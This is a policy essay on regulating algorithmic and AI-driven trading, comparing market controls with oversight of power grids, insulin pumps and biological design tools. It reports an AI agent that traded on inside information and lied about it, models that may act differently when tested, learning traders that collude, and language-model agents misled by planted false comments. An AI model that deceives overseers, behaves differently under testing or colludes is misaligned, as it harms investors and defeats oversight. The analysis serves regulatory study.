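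Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion. The firm, a large market maker with an interest in continuous trading, found that the number of shares on offer near the market price more than doubled. It also claimed that the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed, but it inferred the gap from how much prices moved over two minutes, a crude substitute for measuring it from quotes. Indriawan and his coauthors estimated the gap from actual quotes and unfilled auction orders, so their result on trading costs is more convincing.

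A later study that Aldridge describes found that continuous trading clearly helped the shares of small and medium-sized companies but made little difference to the price efficiency of large companies' shares. Together, the studies suggest that auctions suit heavily traded shares better than thinly traded ones. The evidence is inconclusive, because Taiwan's auctions were 50 times as far apart as the proposed ones, and Taiwan's switch to continuous trading coincided with the start of the pandemic.

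Exchanges have little reason to experiment with frequent batch auctions. Their revenue depends on trading volume, which rose in Taiwan after the exchange there switched from batch auctions to continuous trading. Major exchanges had not adopted frequent batch auctions as their main way of trading when *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) reviewed the proposal.

### Calls to ban or tax high-frequency trading

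According to Romero's *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (2015), critics of high-frequency trading think it makes markets unstable and disadvantages investors who can't afford the fastest connections. The investor Charlie Munger called it legalized front-running, meaning that fast traders profit by getting ahead of other people's orders. The economist Joseph Stiglitz argued in 2014 that it mostly redistributes money from people who research companies to people who react quickly, and he favored taxing or restricting it.

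Others doubt that high-frequency trading supplies liquidity where investors need it. *Pricing, liquidity and the control of dynamic systems in finance and economics* (2011) points out that high-frequency traders prefer heavily traded shares, which already have plenty of buyers and sellers.

The European Parliament came close to a ban in 2012, when it voted to make every order stay in the book for at least half a second. A market maker could not have withdrawn an outdated quote during that time, so most high-frequency market making would have become unprofitable. EU lawmakers dropped the requirement from the final version of MiFID II.

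A transaction tax could have the same effect. If a $100 share has a one-cent gap between its buying and selling prices, a market maker earns at most a cent for buying and reselling it. A 0.1% tax on the purchase would cost ten cents. Governments that tax share purchases usually avoid this result. France, for example, exempts market making and taxes only the shares a buyer still holds at the end of the day.

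Defenders reply that algorithms made trading cheaper. The economists Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld studied the New York Stock Exchange's staged introduction of automatic quoting in 2003 and found that algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, especially for large companies. Because the introduction was staged, the study is good evidence about algorithms in general, but it predates the fastest trading and does not show that going from milliseconds to microseconds helped anyone.

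Canada provides a more direct test of a tax, because in 2012 its market regulator began charging firms for each message they sent. Katya Malinova, Andreas Park and Ryan Riordan found that orders, trades and cancellations fell by 30%, while the gap between buying and selling prices widened by 9%. A ban would therefore probably raise costs for ordinary investors, at least unless market design also changed to make speed less valuable.

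### Regulation AT

The CFTC's attempt to supervise algorithmic traders directly shows how far American regulators could go. In December 2015 its commissioners unanimously proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. It would have required risk controls at the trading firm, the firm that clears its trades and the exchange. Firms using algorithms through direct electronic access would have had to register. They and other registered firms would have had to keep their source code in a repository open to the agency's staff, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal*.

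The proposal's most disputed provision would have let the CFTC obtain trading firms' source code without a subpoena. The agency could already obtain code with a subpoena, which a firm can challenge in court. Trading firms regard their code as their most valuable property and feared leaks. Commissioner Brian Quintenz later called the provision "likely unconstitutional".

The CFTC received 54 comment letters, held a public meeting in June 2016 and received 19 more. In November it published a revised version that reduced the levels of controls from three to two and required the commissioners themselves to approve any demand for source code. Many of the 27 letters that followed called the rules too detailed or too expensive. The proposal then stalled, and in June 2020 the commissioners voted three to two to withdraw it. They also ruled out registering additional kinds of traders or obtaining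 source code without a subpoena.

The replacement was the CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021), which applies to exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, apply risk controls to all electronic orders, and notify the CFTC of significant disruptions. It complies if its rules and controls are reasonably designed for those purposes.

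Supporters and opponents agreed that the principles would change little in practice. Quintenz said they merely codified what exchanges already did. Behnam, who voted against them, asked whether they were more than a box to check. Dan Berkovitz, who voted to publish them for comment but opposed withdrawing Regulation AT, thought they would probably have no practical effect.

The chairman, Heath Tarbert, argued that a detailed list of controls would have frozen the technology of 2015 into law. Europe's RTS 6 weakens this argument, because it names the types of control but lets firms set and update the limits. Quintenz also argued that self-interest already led firms to deal with most of the risks, but Knight Capital's missing capital limit is evidence against that.

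Losing access to source code probably mattered less than losing the mandatory controls at trading firms. For example, reading Knight's new code would not have revealed the faulty installation, but a firm-wide limit would have contained the damage.

Surprisingly, the bans met less resistance than closer oversight did. The ban on stub quotes drew no comments and the ban on unfiltered access had broad support, but a proposal to supervise lawful trading more closely failed after almost five years. A narrow ban doesn't burden firms that don't use the practice, and it may hurt their competitors. Registration and code inspection would have burdened many firms, including careful ones.

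### Three kinds of restriction

The choice between "oversight" and "prohibition" hides a distinction between banning a system and banning something people do with it.

| Restriction | What is illegal | Example in trading | What the regulator must find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a kind of system | Running the system at all, however carefully | None; proposals to ban high-frequency trading failed | Whether a system belongs to the banned kind |
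| Ban on a kind of conduct or access | A particular act or connection, whatever system is behind it | Stub quotes, spoofing, unfiltered access, trading without a required license | Whether the act or connection occurred and, for spoofing, what the trader intended |
| Supervision of what remains | Running a lawful system without the required tests, limits or monitoring | RTS 6, the Market Access Rule | How the firm builds, tests and controls its systems |

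A restriction that works as a ban belongs in the first row, whatever it is called. For example, a tax ten times as large as a market maker's earnings would prohibit high-frequency market making as effectively as a law against it. Batch auctions fit none of the rows, because they keep fast programs legal but remove much of the reward for speed.

Trading is therefore evidence that regulators can manage without the first kind of restriction, but it is not evidence that supervision works without the second. A broker cannot check orders that never pass through its systems, so regulators had to ban unfiltered access before the checks could work.

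## Do the rules still work when the algorithm learns or is an AI agent?

A limit on order size works the same way whether a fixed rule, a neural network or an AI agent produced the order. But firms also have to test the program, notice when it changes and understand roughly how it works, all of which are harder when its behavior comes from training. Experiments in simulated markets also suggest that learning programs can do harm together even when each stays within its own firm's limits.

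Some firms now use advanced AI to produce a trading signal, such as a forecast that a share will rise, according to ESMA's February 2026 briefing. A conventional algorithm then turns the signal into orders, often with no human involved. This makes control easier because the firm can put its limits in the conventional algorithm.

ESMA expects firms to consider the full range of possible signals when they set those limits, including signals from non-deterministic technology, which can give different outputs for the same input. Suppose a program buys 1,000 shares for every percentage point of price rise that a model predicts. If the model returns 40 instead of 0.4, the program orders 40,000 shares instead of 400. A limit of 2,000 shares stops the order whether or not anyone knows why the model made the mistake.

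### Does a test predict live behavior?

A fixed program normally does the same thing every time it receives the same market data, so one test shows how it responds to that data. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, and an agent built on one may trade differently on two identical mornings. If the agent makes a serious mistake in a fraction *p* of its decisions, the probability that *n* independent tests reveal no mistake is:

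(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ *e*^(−*pn*)

Suppose an AI trading agent makes a serious mistake once in every 100,000 decisions on average. A firm that tests 10,000 decisions has a 90% chance of not seeing the mistake. If the agent then makes 50,000 decisions a day in the market, it has a 39% chance of making the mistake on its first day. The firm would need about 300,000 tests without a mistake to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000. A computer can run that many tests, but the result applies only to market conditions like those in the tests.

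Some AI models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Breeden (2026) pointed to evidence of this in *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as a deputy governor of the Bank of England. A firm could then run enough tests and still be wrong about how its model behaves outside them.

Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) similarly argue in *The Agentic Regulator* that the guidance American banks follow for financial models assumes a stable model, which a bank validates once and then reviews periodically. RTS 6 is less open to this criticism because it also requires real-time monitoring. But monitoring reveals a fault only once the program is trading, so the order limits matter more when the tests are less reliable.

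### When has a program changed?

ESMA's advice to consider a new test after retraining is easy to apply to a major update but harder to apply to small recalibrations. Suppose a firm retrains its program every night, and the program's typical order grows by 1% each time. After 60 nights the order is 82% larger, but if the firm compares each version only with the previous night's, it never sees a difference of more than 1%.

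The firm could instead compare every version with the last one it fully tested, and test again once the difference passes a set amount. ESMA expects firms to manage the risk of accumulated changes but doesn't prescribe a method or a threshold.

An agent's behavior can also change when the firm has done nothing. The company that supplies the language model may update it. Such an update probably counts as a material change, but the firm can test the new version only if it knows about the update. The agent may also read a news article that leads it to trade differently. The article would not count as a modification of the program, so the duty to test again would not apply.

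A program that learned from every live trade would have no fixed version to test. Such programs may be uncommon, because learning in a live market is slow and expensive. Hedge funds often train trading programs in simulated markets first, according to *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025). A firm that does this can freeze the trained program and test it before using it.

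### Can staff explain what the program does?

Compliance staff need a general understanding of their firm's algorithms, so ESMA concludes that the algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. ESMA also wants regulators to check how firms address AI in their annual self-assessments. It does not define what counts as a sufficient explanation.

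A programmer can usually find the line of code that caused a fixed-rule algorithm to place an order. For a neural network, the firm may only be able to show which inputs, such as a surplus of sell orders, tend to matter most. A language model can explain its decisions in writing, but the explanation may not give its real reasons. *AI Governance in Algorithmic Trading* (Azzutti, 2024) cites a demonstration at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, in which an AI agent traded on inside information and then lied about it.

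Alessio Azzutti, a law lecturer at the University of Glasgow, is also concerned about bans on market manipulation. He writes that in most countries these bans depend on proving intent or some other state of mind. Prosecutors had the programmer's testimony against Michael Coscia, but if a program discovered spoofing through trial and error, there might be no such witness.

European regulators can also penalize a firm for poor controls without proving that anyone intended to manipulate the market, because MiFID II requires firms to have effective controls against using their trading systems for market abuse. This power is likely to become more important as firms use more learning systems.

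### Traders that learn to collude

Competition between well-informed traders normally moves prices quickly toward what an asset is worth. Dou and colleagues simulated a market to see whether traders that use reinforcement learning would keep competing.

Suppose two traders learn that a share trading at $100 is worth $112, and every 100 shares they buy raises the price by $1. The table applies the formulas in the economists' model to these invented numbers.

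| What the traders do | Shares each buys | Final price | Profit each makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 400 | $108 | $1,600 |
| Both hold back | 300 | $106 | $1,800 |
| One holds back and the other takes advantage | 300 and 450 | $107.50 | $1,350 and $2,025 |

Both traders earn more if both hold back, but each could earn even more by buying 450 shares while the other buys 300. Human traders would usually need some agreement to resist that temptation. Other investors lose when the traders hold back, because the price reflects less of what the traders know and anyone who sells gets $106 instead of $108.

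The simulated traders could not communicate, and nobody programmed them to cooperate. Each used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, which keeps a table of estimates of how profitable each order size is in each situation. In the main experiments there were two traders, each with 15 order sizes and 3,100 situations. A situation consisted of the last price, the last asset's true value and the current asset's true value. After each trade, the program updated one estimate:

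new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit + *ρ* × best estimate for the next situation)

Here *α*, the weight on the newest result, was 0.01, and *ρ*, the weight on future profits, was 0.95. The programs chose order sizes at random at first, then relied increasingly on their estimates. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 separate simulations, each of which ran until neither trader's strategy had changed for a million trading periods. This took between 20 million and 50 billion periods.

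The traders learned to trade less aggressively and made more money than they would have by competing. Greater collusion also made the market less liquid and its prices less accurate. The economists found that the collusion arose in two ways, depending on how much random trading there was.

When there was little random trading and many investors ignored short-term news, the last price was a good sign of how the other program had traded. The programs avoided aggressive trading as long as prices moved moderately. After a sharp move, which was likely if one of them had traded aggressively, both traded aggressively for a while. This punished the program that had done so first, although neither had any concept of punishment.

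When there was a lot of random trading, the programs avoided large orders because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose a trader in the example buys 450 shares just as random buyers push the price to $115. It loses $1,350, sharply lowers its estimate of what large orders earn and rarely tries one again. If random sellers give it an unusually large profit instead, it keeps placing large orders until ordinary results correct the estimate. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and both traders become too cautious, which the economists call "artificial stupidity".

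Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", which normally means a secret agreement. He has a point, especially about the second mechanism, which is closer to a shared mistake than a conspiracy. But other investors get worse prices whatever the behavior is called. The lack of an agreement also makes the problem hard to regulate, because competition authorities look for communication or evidence of shared intent.

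A better reason for caution is that the simulated market was much simpler and more stable than a real one. At one trade per second during US trading hours, 20 million periods would take more than three years, and 50 billion would take about 8,500. Real markets would change long before then. A firm could train its program in a simulator, but the program would then face rivals it had not trained against. Researchers also generally expect collusion to become less likely as the number of competitors grows. The experiments show that learning programs can come to collude by themselves, but in 2024 Azzutti found no clear evidence of this from real financial markets.

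### Agents that make the same mistake

Markets can produce good prices even when individual traders are naive, as long as their mistakes are independent and largely cancel out. Aldridge warns that AI agents may make the same mistakes if they use the same model or learned from similar data.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested this by giving seven language models 64 invented market situations, with five attempts at each. They removed the part of each model's trading explained by the gap between the price and the asset's true value, then compared the rest, which reflected things like recent trends and analysts' opinions. Pairs of models that were more capable on general tests were more alike in this remaining behavior. Whether the same company had built both models made no significant difference.

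The study compares 21 pairs of models, but all of them come from the same seven models, so the statistical evidence is weaker than 21 independent observations would provide. The effect of such similarity is easier to establish. If *σ*² is the variance of each agent's remaining behavior and *ρ* is now the average correlation between agents, the variance of the average across *N* agents is:

(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*²

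Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second. In the experiment, a single model's variance was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010. With 100 independent agents, the variance of the average would fall to about 0.0002. With the correlation the researchers measured, it would fall only to slightly above 0.010.

The researchers then simulated a market in which an asset's true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Language-model agents traded alongside programs that bought and sold at random. When the agents received accurate information, prices followed the true value more closely as the share of agents grew. In a second test, every agent read eight comments each round, which were either all general market remarks or all claims that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high.

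| Model | Average pricing error with accurate information | Orders in the right direction, general remarks | Orders in the right direction, false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite (first test) or Flash (second test) | 1.33 | 100% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.69 | 100% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.10 | 100% | 42% |

With the false claims and no other traders in the market, the agents raised the average pricing error to five to seven times its baseline. Sonnet's orders moved the price the wrong way more often than the right way.

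The second test was harsh because the comments told the agents to trade on the lower value, so it partly measured whether they would follow instructions from an unreliable source. The simulated market also had no skeptical investors, who would have profited by buying from the misled agents. Still, the same agents that improved prices with good information made them much worse with bad information. A firm that tested its agent only with accurate data would have missed the harm.

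A simulation in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) suggests that agents do not always herd. The article appeared in a European Central Bank (ECB) research bulletin but gives the authors' own views. The simulation covered investment funds, not trading on an exchange. Each simulated investor decided whether to keep its shares or sell them back to a fund. If too many sold, the fund could fail and leave the others with nothing.

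The Q-learning investors all sold, even when the fund was healthy enough that they had no good reason to. During training, each failure made them less willing to stay invested, much as unlucky losses made Dou and colleagues' traders avoid large orders. This excessive caution hurt the investors, although it had helped the traders who colluded.

Language-model investors never sold when the fund was strong. When the fund was neither strong nor weak, identical models with identical instructions made different predictions about what the others would do, so their decisions were hard to anticipate. Their decisions became more alike when each model received its own imprecise information about the fund.

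These findings can be reconciled with those of Ross and colleagues. Language models seem to act alike when the information they read points clearly in one direction, and to diverge when it doesn't. Regulators can't assume that AI agents will all panic or all stay calm, because the type of AI and the information it receives both affect how it behaves.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) launched *Project Logos* (2026) in June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project will put language-model agents in charge of simulated investment portfolios and compare their decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules. BIS wants to identify what causes agents to act alike, whether this amplifies stress and which interventions change it. The project is still in progress, and its launch announcement contains no results.

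### Why a firm's limits miss both problems

Order limits protect against trades that are unusually large, frequent or badly priced. Colluding traders place smaller orders than competing ones. In the example above, each buys 300 shares instead of 400, so a 500-share limit is even less likely to stop them. Smaller orders also move the price less, so a trading halt is less likely. A risk manager who saw only one firm's orders would have no reason to object.

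Agents that herd can also each place a reasonable order. Suppose 40 firms each decide whether to buy or sell €1 million of a share, and each has a limit of €1.2 million. If they decide independently and either choice is equally likely, the typical imbalance between buying and selling is about €6 million. If their decisions have a correlation of 0.48, roughly what Ross and colleagues found for part of their models' behavior, the typical imbalance is about €28 million. If all 40 sell, the imbalance is €40 million, and every firm is still within its limit.

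Lowering every firm's limit would reduce the total, but it would also block useful trades on ordinary days. More careful testing would not solve the problem either, because a firm cannot test its agent against its competitors' private programs. Solving it requires someone to look at many firms together.

Exchanges can do part of this, since they receive orders from all their members. But each European exchange watches only its own market, and Azzutti considers supervision across markets ineffective. Kurshan and colleagues propose that regulators run their own monitoring agents to analyze anonymized data from many firms for signs of collusion or instability. Such a system could fairly easily detect 40 firms selling at once. Collusion would be much harder to detect, because the regulator would have to estimate how the firms would have traded if they had been competing.

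### Trading and the EU's AI Act

The AI Act imposes its strictest duties, short of prohibition, on AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Algorithmic trading is not currently in that category, although ESMA notes that the list is subject to annual review. A trading system that deals directly with private individuals may still have to meet the Act's transparency requirements. If a system qualifies as AI under the Act, the firm must build any applicable duties into its governance of algorithms under RTS 6.

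Azzutti believes AI trading deserves closer regulation. In his summary of the article *The Hare-Tortoise Race in Law & Technology*, he compares MiFID II's Article 17(2), which covers what firms must tell their regulators, with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. He finds the Act more detailed on risk management, data governance, technical documentation, transparency and human oversight. He also criticizes European supervisors for relying heavily on firms' self-assessments and playing little part in testing.

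The comparison uses only Article 17(2), which makes the trading rules look weaker than they are because much of their detail is in RTS 6. The AI Act's duties also fall mainly on companies that provide AI systems, while the trading rules govern firms that use them. But Azzutti identifies a real gap in data governance. RTS 6 was not written for programs that learn, and it has no equivalent to the Act's detailed requirements for training data. A model trained only on calm markets could pass many tests and still react badly to a crash.

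He proposes classifying trading systems by their AI methods, their capability and their "materiality" (roughly, how much depends on them). Materiality seems the most useful. The program that set off the flash crash followed a simple rule, so classifying it by its methods would probably have put it in the lowest category.

The present rules apply to any algorithm, whatever its technology, so regulators don't need to decide whether a program counts as AI, and a firm can't escape the limits by changing its technology. This is a strong argument for keeping the order limits as they are. It is a weaker argument for keeping the testing and documentation rules unchanged, because a learning system requires evidence that isn't needed for a fixed program. Neither the present rules nor the AI Act's high-risk requirements deal well with herding or collusion, because both apply to one system at a time.

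### Private investors' agents

Private investors increasingly ask language models for financial advice, according to Anand and colleagues. An agent with access to a brokerage account could also place trades. The investor would have no risk department, no testing environment and perhaps little idea of how the agent works.

Most of the responsibility would then probably fall on the broker, as it does when a broker executes orders from another firm's algorithm. The examples in ESMA's briefing concern professional participants and foreign companies, so it is less clear how the duties apply to a customer using an AI assistant. In the United States, a broker with market access must check an agent's orders like any others.

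These checks can stop an agent that tries to buy $40,000 of shares with $4,000 in the account, but they would not stop 100,000 customers from each selling $2,000 of the same fund, $200 million in total, on the advice of the same model. Anand and colleagues suggest that financial institutions may need to know whether and how their customers use AI. They also propose adding questions about technological competence to the questionnaires that investment firms already give clients under MiFID II.

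### Guardrails for the whole market

Breeden told the ECB's forum in Sintra in June 2026 that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She said existing regulatory frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a person approve everything an agent does is unlikely to be realistic.

Breeden was talking about payments as well as trading, and the criticism applies less to trading, where the rules already assume that nobody approves each order. Those rules are less suited to agents at different firms that choose their own strategies but rely on the same underlying model. For Breeden, the question is therefore now both whether each firm can use its models well and whether the financial system can observe and contain the resulting behavior.

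Two of the ideas she wants researchers to explore go beyond the present rules. Developers could add public goals, such as financial stability, to the agents' objectives. Regulators could introduce guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models cause a collapse. Anand and colleagues also suggest that circuit breakers may be needed.

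International work is at an early stage. On June 10, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from major economies, began a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI. A week later, G7 leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI's opportunities and risks, including in finance. Neither step creates new duties for trading firms.

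The United States already has a market-wide trading halt, which would apply to a fall caused by AI agents. But it begins only after the S&P 500 has fallen 7%. If agents are selling because of a false news story, they may also start selling again when the market reopens, unless someone has exposed the story during the halt.

Before prices fell that far, a regulator could use a kill switch that stops only AI agents. It would have to know which orders came from agents and, if the fault lay in one language model, which agents relied on that model. Firms' records of which algorithm sent an order may not be enough to establish this quickly across the market. The regulator could shut down every agent without identifying the faulty ones, but that would also remove any agents that were buying.

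## Which features of trading make this oversight possible, and where else are they found?

The controls on trading depend on features of markets that other fields may lack. A broker can block a bad order because the order passes through its computers as a few numbers. An exchange can stop trading for five minutes because most investors can wait that long. Premise 4 of the argument from trading is that the conditions that make this oversight possible also exist in other fields. The premise fails for any field where those conditions are missing and nobody can create them.

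### Eight features the rules depend on

| Feature of trading | Controls that depend on it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Every order passes through a gateway | Pre-trade controls, kill switches | Orders reach the market unchecked, as they did under unfiltered access |
| An order is a few numbers | Hard blocks, price collars | A computer can't tell which outputs to block |
| Trading can pause at a tolerable cost | Circuit breakers, automatic shutoffs | False alarms do serious harm, so operators hesitate to stop |
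| Much of the harm is money, and exchanges can cancel some trades | Cancellation, compensation | Nobody can repair the damage from a failure |
| A licensed firm answers for each order | Testing duties, annual reviews, fines | The regulator has nobody to question or punish |
| Exchanges and brokers keep complete records | Surveillance, investigations | Investigators can't establish what went wrong |
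| Small failures are frequent | Adjusting limits in light of experience | Limits rest on guesswork until a disaster |
| The firm bears much of its own loss | Letting firms choose their own limits | Firms have little reason to choose strict ones |

Regulators created some of these features. Many orders did not pass through a gateway until the SEC banned unfiltered access, and in 2010 the CFTC did not yet routinely receive records of unfilled orders. Governments could also require gateways or better records in other fields. Other features come from trading itself, and no law can create them in fields that lack them.

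One feature that makes this oversight possible is the simplicity of an order. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) proposes writing a broker's limits in Lean 4, a language for proofs that a computer can verify. If an AI agent proposes an order above the size limit, the proof fails and the gateway rejects the order. This works because a limit such as "no more than 2,000 shares" has an exact meaning, and no similar proof could show that an order is wise.

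The cost of a pause determines how quickly a control should act. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *H* the harm that stopping would prevent and *C* the cost of stopping. Stopping is worthwhile if:

*pH* > *C*

If a real fault would cost investors $2 million and a halt costs them $20,000, an exchange should halt trading even if only one alarm in 50 is real. If a halt costs $1 million, the exchange should wait until the alarm is more likely than not to be real, and by then much of the damage might have happened.

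Frequent small failures help regulators set limits. A count of random events typically varies by about its square root, so the 10,763 pauses in US shares in 2025 would give the yearly rate to within about 1% if they were independent. Pauses come in clusters, so the estimate is somewhat less precise. Regulators learn far less from rare accidents, so the 16 years since the flash crash are weak evidence about the rules.

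*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) disputes the view that harm in trading is easy to repair. It rates AI agents in seven fields on six properties that make a compromised agent more dangerous, including actions that nobody can undo and harm that arrives faster than anyone can review it. Trading is the only field rated high on all six. The ratings are the researchers' own judgments, but a trader usually can't reverse a sale, since exchanges cancel only extreme trades. Money can still compensate the person who lost, but it can't compensate someone who has died. Mistakes spread fast in trading, but controls are also unusually easy to build there.

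### Three other narrow systems

A grid controller matches electricity production to use. A closed-loop insulin pump measures a diabetic patient's blood sugar and adjusts the insulin it delivers. A biological design tool is an AI model that is trained on data such as protein or DNA sequences and proposes new ones.

| Feature | Grid controller | Insulin pump | Biological design tool |
|---|---|---|---|
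| Gateway | Yes, the system that sends commands to power plants | Yes, the pump | Only later, for example when someone orders DNA |
| Outputs a machine can check | Mostly; commands are in megawatts | Partly; a dose is a number, but the safe dose keeps changing | Poorly |
| Tolerable pause | For the controller, but not for the grid | For a short time | Yes, but it doesn't recall earlier designs |
| Repairable harm | Partly; blackouts can kill | Only if someone treats the patient in time | No |
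| Accountable firm | Yes, the grid operator | Usually the manufacturer | Unclear if anyone can download the tool |
| Complete records | Largely | Largely, in the device's logs | Only if the developer runs the tool itself |
| Frequent small failures | Yes | Yes | No |
| Firm bears its own loss | Partly | Partly; the patient suffers the injury | No; the harm could exceed any developer's assets |

### The power grid

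When customers use more electricity than power plants produce, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal level, 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. Every few seconds, a control program calculates the imbalance in its area. In simplified form:

error = (actual exports − scheduled exports) + *β* × (actual frequency − normal frequency)

Here *β* converts a frequency difference into megawatts. If exports are on schedule, *β* is 1,000 megawatts per hertz, and the frequency is 59.98 hertz, the error is −20 megawatts. The program then signals power plants to produce 20 megawatts more.

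A size limit works on this command much as it does on a trading order. The operator could block any change above 100 megawatts, whether a formula or a neural network proposed it.

Pausing a power grid is much harder. Operators can switch off the program, because power plants also respond to frequency on their own and staff can give them instructions directly. But the grid has to keep running, so there is no harmless equivalent of a market-wide trading halt. When the frequency in continental Europe falls to 49 hertz, relays automatically start disconnecting some customers to keep the power on for the rest. Restarting is also slower than in US share trading, which reopens 15 minutes after a market-wide halt. After mainland Spain and Portugal lost power around midday on April 28, 2025, engineers needed until the early hours of the next morning to restore the transmission network.

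Grid operators cannot pause the grid, so they run it with enough spare capacity to survive the sudden loss of any single large plant or line. An exchange does not need to keep buyers in reserve, because it can pause trading.

The blackout of August 14, 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, resembles the accident at Knight Capital. A joint US-Canadian task force found that alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had stopped working nearly two hours before the failure spread across the region, and the operators had not noticed. Investigators struggled to reconstruct the sequence of events because the clocks on many recording devices showed different times. In 2005 Congress passed a law that made reliability standards mandatory.

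The epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that the blackout also caused about 90 additional deaths in New York City. Utilities bear only part of the cost of a blackout because their terms of service often limit what customers can claim. An electricity regulator therefore has more reason than a financial regulator to set the limits itself.

### The insulin pump

An insulin pump is an almost perfect gateway, since every dose passes through it, and it can refuse a dose above a maximum. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* points out that hospitals apply a similar check when a doctor orders a drug.

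But a dose that is safe at noon can be dangerous an hour later. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's blood sugar by 50 milligrams per deciliter and the target is 110. The sensor reads 200 when the true level is 120. The program calculates a dose of (200 − 110)/50 = 1.8 units, which would take the patient from 120 to about 30, low enough to cause a seizure. A maximum dose of 5 units would not prevent this. Real systems usually give corrections gradually and suspend insulin when blood sugar is falling, but they rely on the same sensor to detect the fall.

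An insulin pump can be switched off safely only for a short time. Most pumps hold only fast-acting insulin, so a patient who receives none for several hours can develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening buildup of acid in the blood. In 2024 the manufacturer Tandem Diabetes Care had to correct an iPhone app that could repeatedly crash and restart, draining the pump's battery until it shut down. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, counted 224 reported injuries and no deaths. A sudden stop is a good response to a faulty trading program, but a pump needs a fallback, such as a preset dose rate, and an alarm so the patient knows to take over.

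The regulator learns from such reports because malfunctions are common and most don't kill anyone. Responsibility is also usually clear, although some patients run open-source control software that no manufacturer is responsible for. Manufacturers' losses give them a weaker incentive to prevent malfunctions than trading firms' losses do. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court blocked many state-law lawsuits over devices that had passed the FDA's most demanding review.

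The insulin pump has most of the features that make trading controls work, yet the FDA still examines the device itself before allowing it to be sold, and the manufacturer often needs permission again for a significant change. Financial regulators, by contrast, let a licensed firm test and authorize its own algorithms. The pump example supports using automatic limits, but it does not show that trading's lighter oversight is enough when people's lives are at stake.

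### The biological design tool

A trading program acts when its order reaches the exchange. A biological design tool only produces information, and a person has to turn the design into something physical. That person may do so months later, in another country, with a copy the developer knows nothing about, when it is too late to block the output.

In 2022 Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues described a related case in chemistry. They worked with a small drug-discovery company whose AI model normally avoided toxic molecules. When they set it to look for toxic ones as a test, it generated about 40,000 candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons. Nobody made the molecules, and molecules predicted to be toxic may not be. The model was narrow and took no action by itself.

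Limiting the number of outputs would not help much either. Order limits contain a faulty trading program because each order does limited damage and the harm builds up over many orders. But a single working design for a dangerous biological agent could be enough to cause serious harm, so a user restricted to ten designs a day would be almost as dangerous as one with no restriction. A numerical limit also can't separate dangerous designs from safe ones, since a sequence that looks harmless may be dangerous and one that looks worrying may come from vaccine research.

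A gateway exists further along, at the specialized companies that sell most laboratories their DNA. Many of these companies check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. In 2025, Microsoft researchers led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz reported that, in tests, such screening software had missed many AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins. After an update, the software caught about 97% of those most likely to still work. The researchers never made the proteins, so they could not confirm which ones were dangerous.

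This gateway is in a similar position to a broker before regulators banned unfiltered access. It helps only if every supplier uses it, because an order that one company refuses may go to another that does not check. A 3% failure rate is also worrying when one dangerous order that gets through could kill many people, though it would be excellent for a price collar, since most bad trading orders cost little.

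Paying for the harm is unrealistic too. If an accident with probability *p* causes harm *H*, and the developer has assets *A*, the developer can expect to pay at most:

*p* × min(*H*, *A*)

A company with $50 million that risks causing $10 billion of harm bears only 0.5% of the expected loss. Strict liability would make it easier to win a case against the company, but the company would still have only $50 million to pay.

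A kill switch is equally limited. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require major AI developers to be able to shut down their models, according to Gartner's *How the New “Kill Switch” Act Demands a New Approach*. Shutting down a model would stop it from producing new designs, but earlier ones would remain in circulation. If the developer had released the model for download, other people's copies would also keep working.

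### Aguirre's virology exception

Aguirre recognizes the problem with narrow biological systems. He writes in a footnote to his licensing proposal that an expert virology system, "even if narrow and passive", should probably go in a higher tier. But his safe harbors from strict liability have no matching exception, so a virology system could face a stricter license requirement and still qualify for the more lenient form of liability.

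Such a system might also count as small. Elsewhere, Aguirre notes that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, used only a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. He cites a rescinded US executive order as a partial precedent for treating biology more strictly. The order set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the general threshold. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by outside estimates, so AlphaFold would have used about 2 × 10²⁰. A virology model trained with that much computation would have been below the order's biological threshold by a factor of about 500.

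The virology example shows why safe harbors are dangerous if they don't account for how much harm a system could do. A system with only a few tasks can still be extremely dangerous if one of those tasks is. An agency could refuse to approve such a system's safety case, but a system small enough for the safe harbor would not need one.

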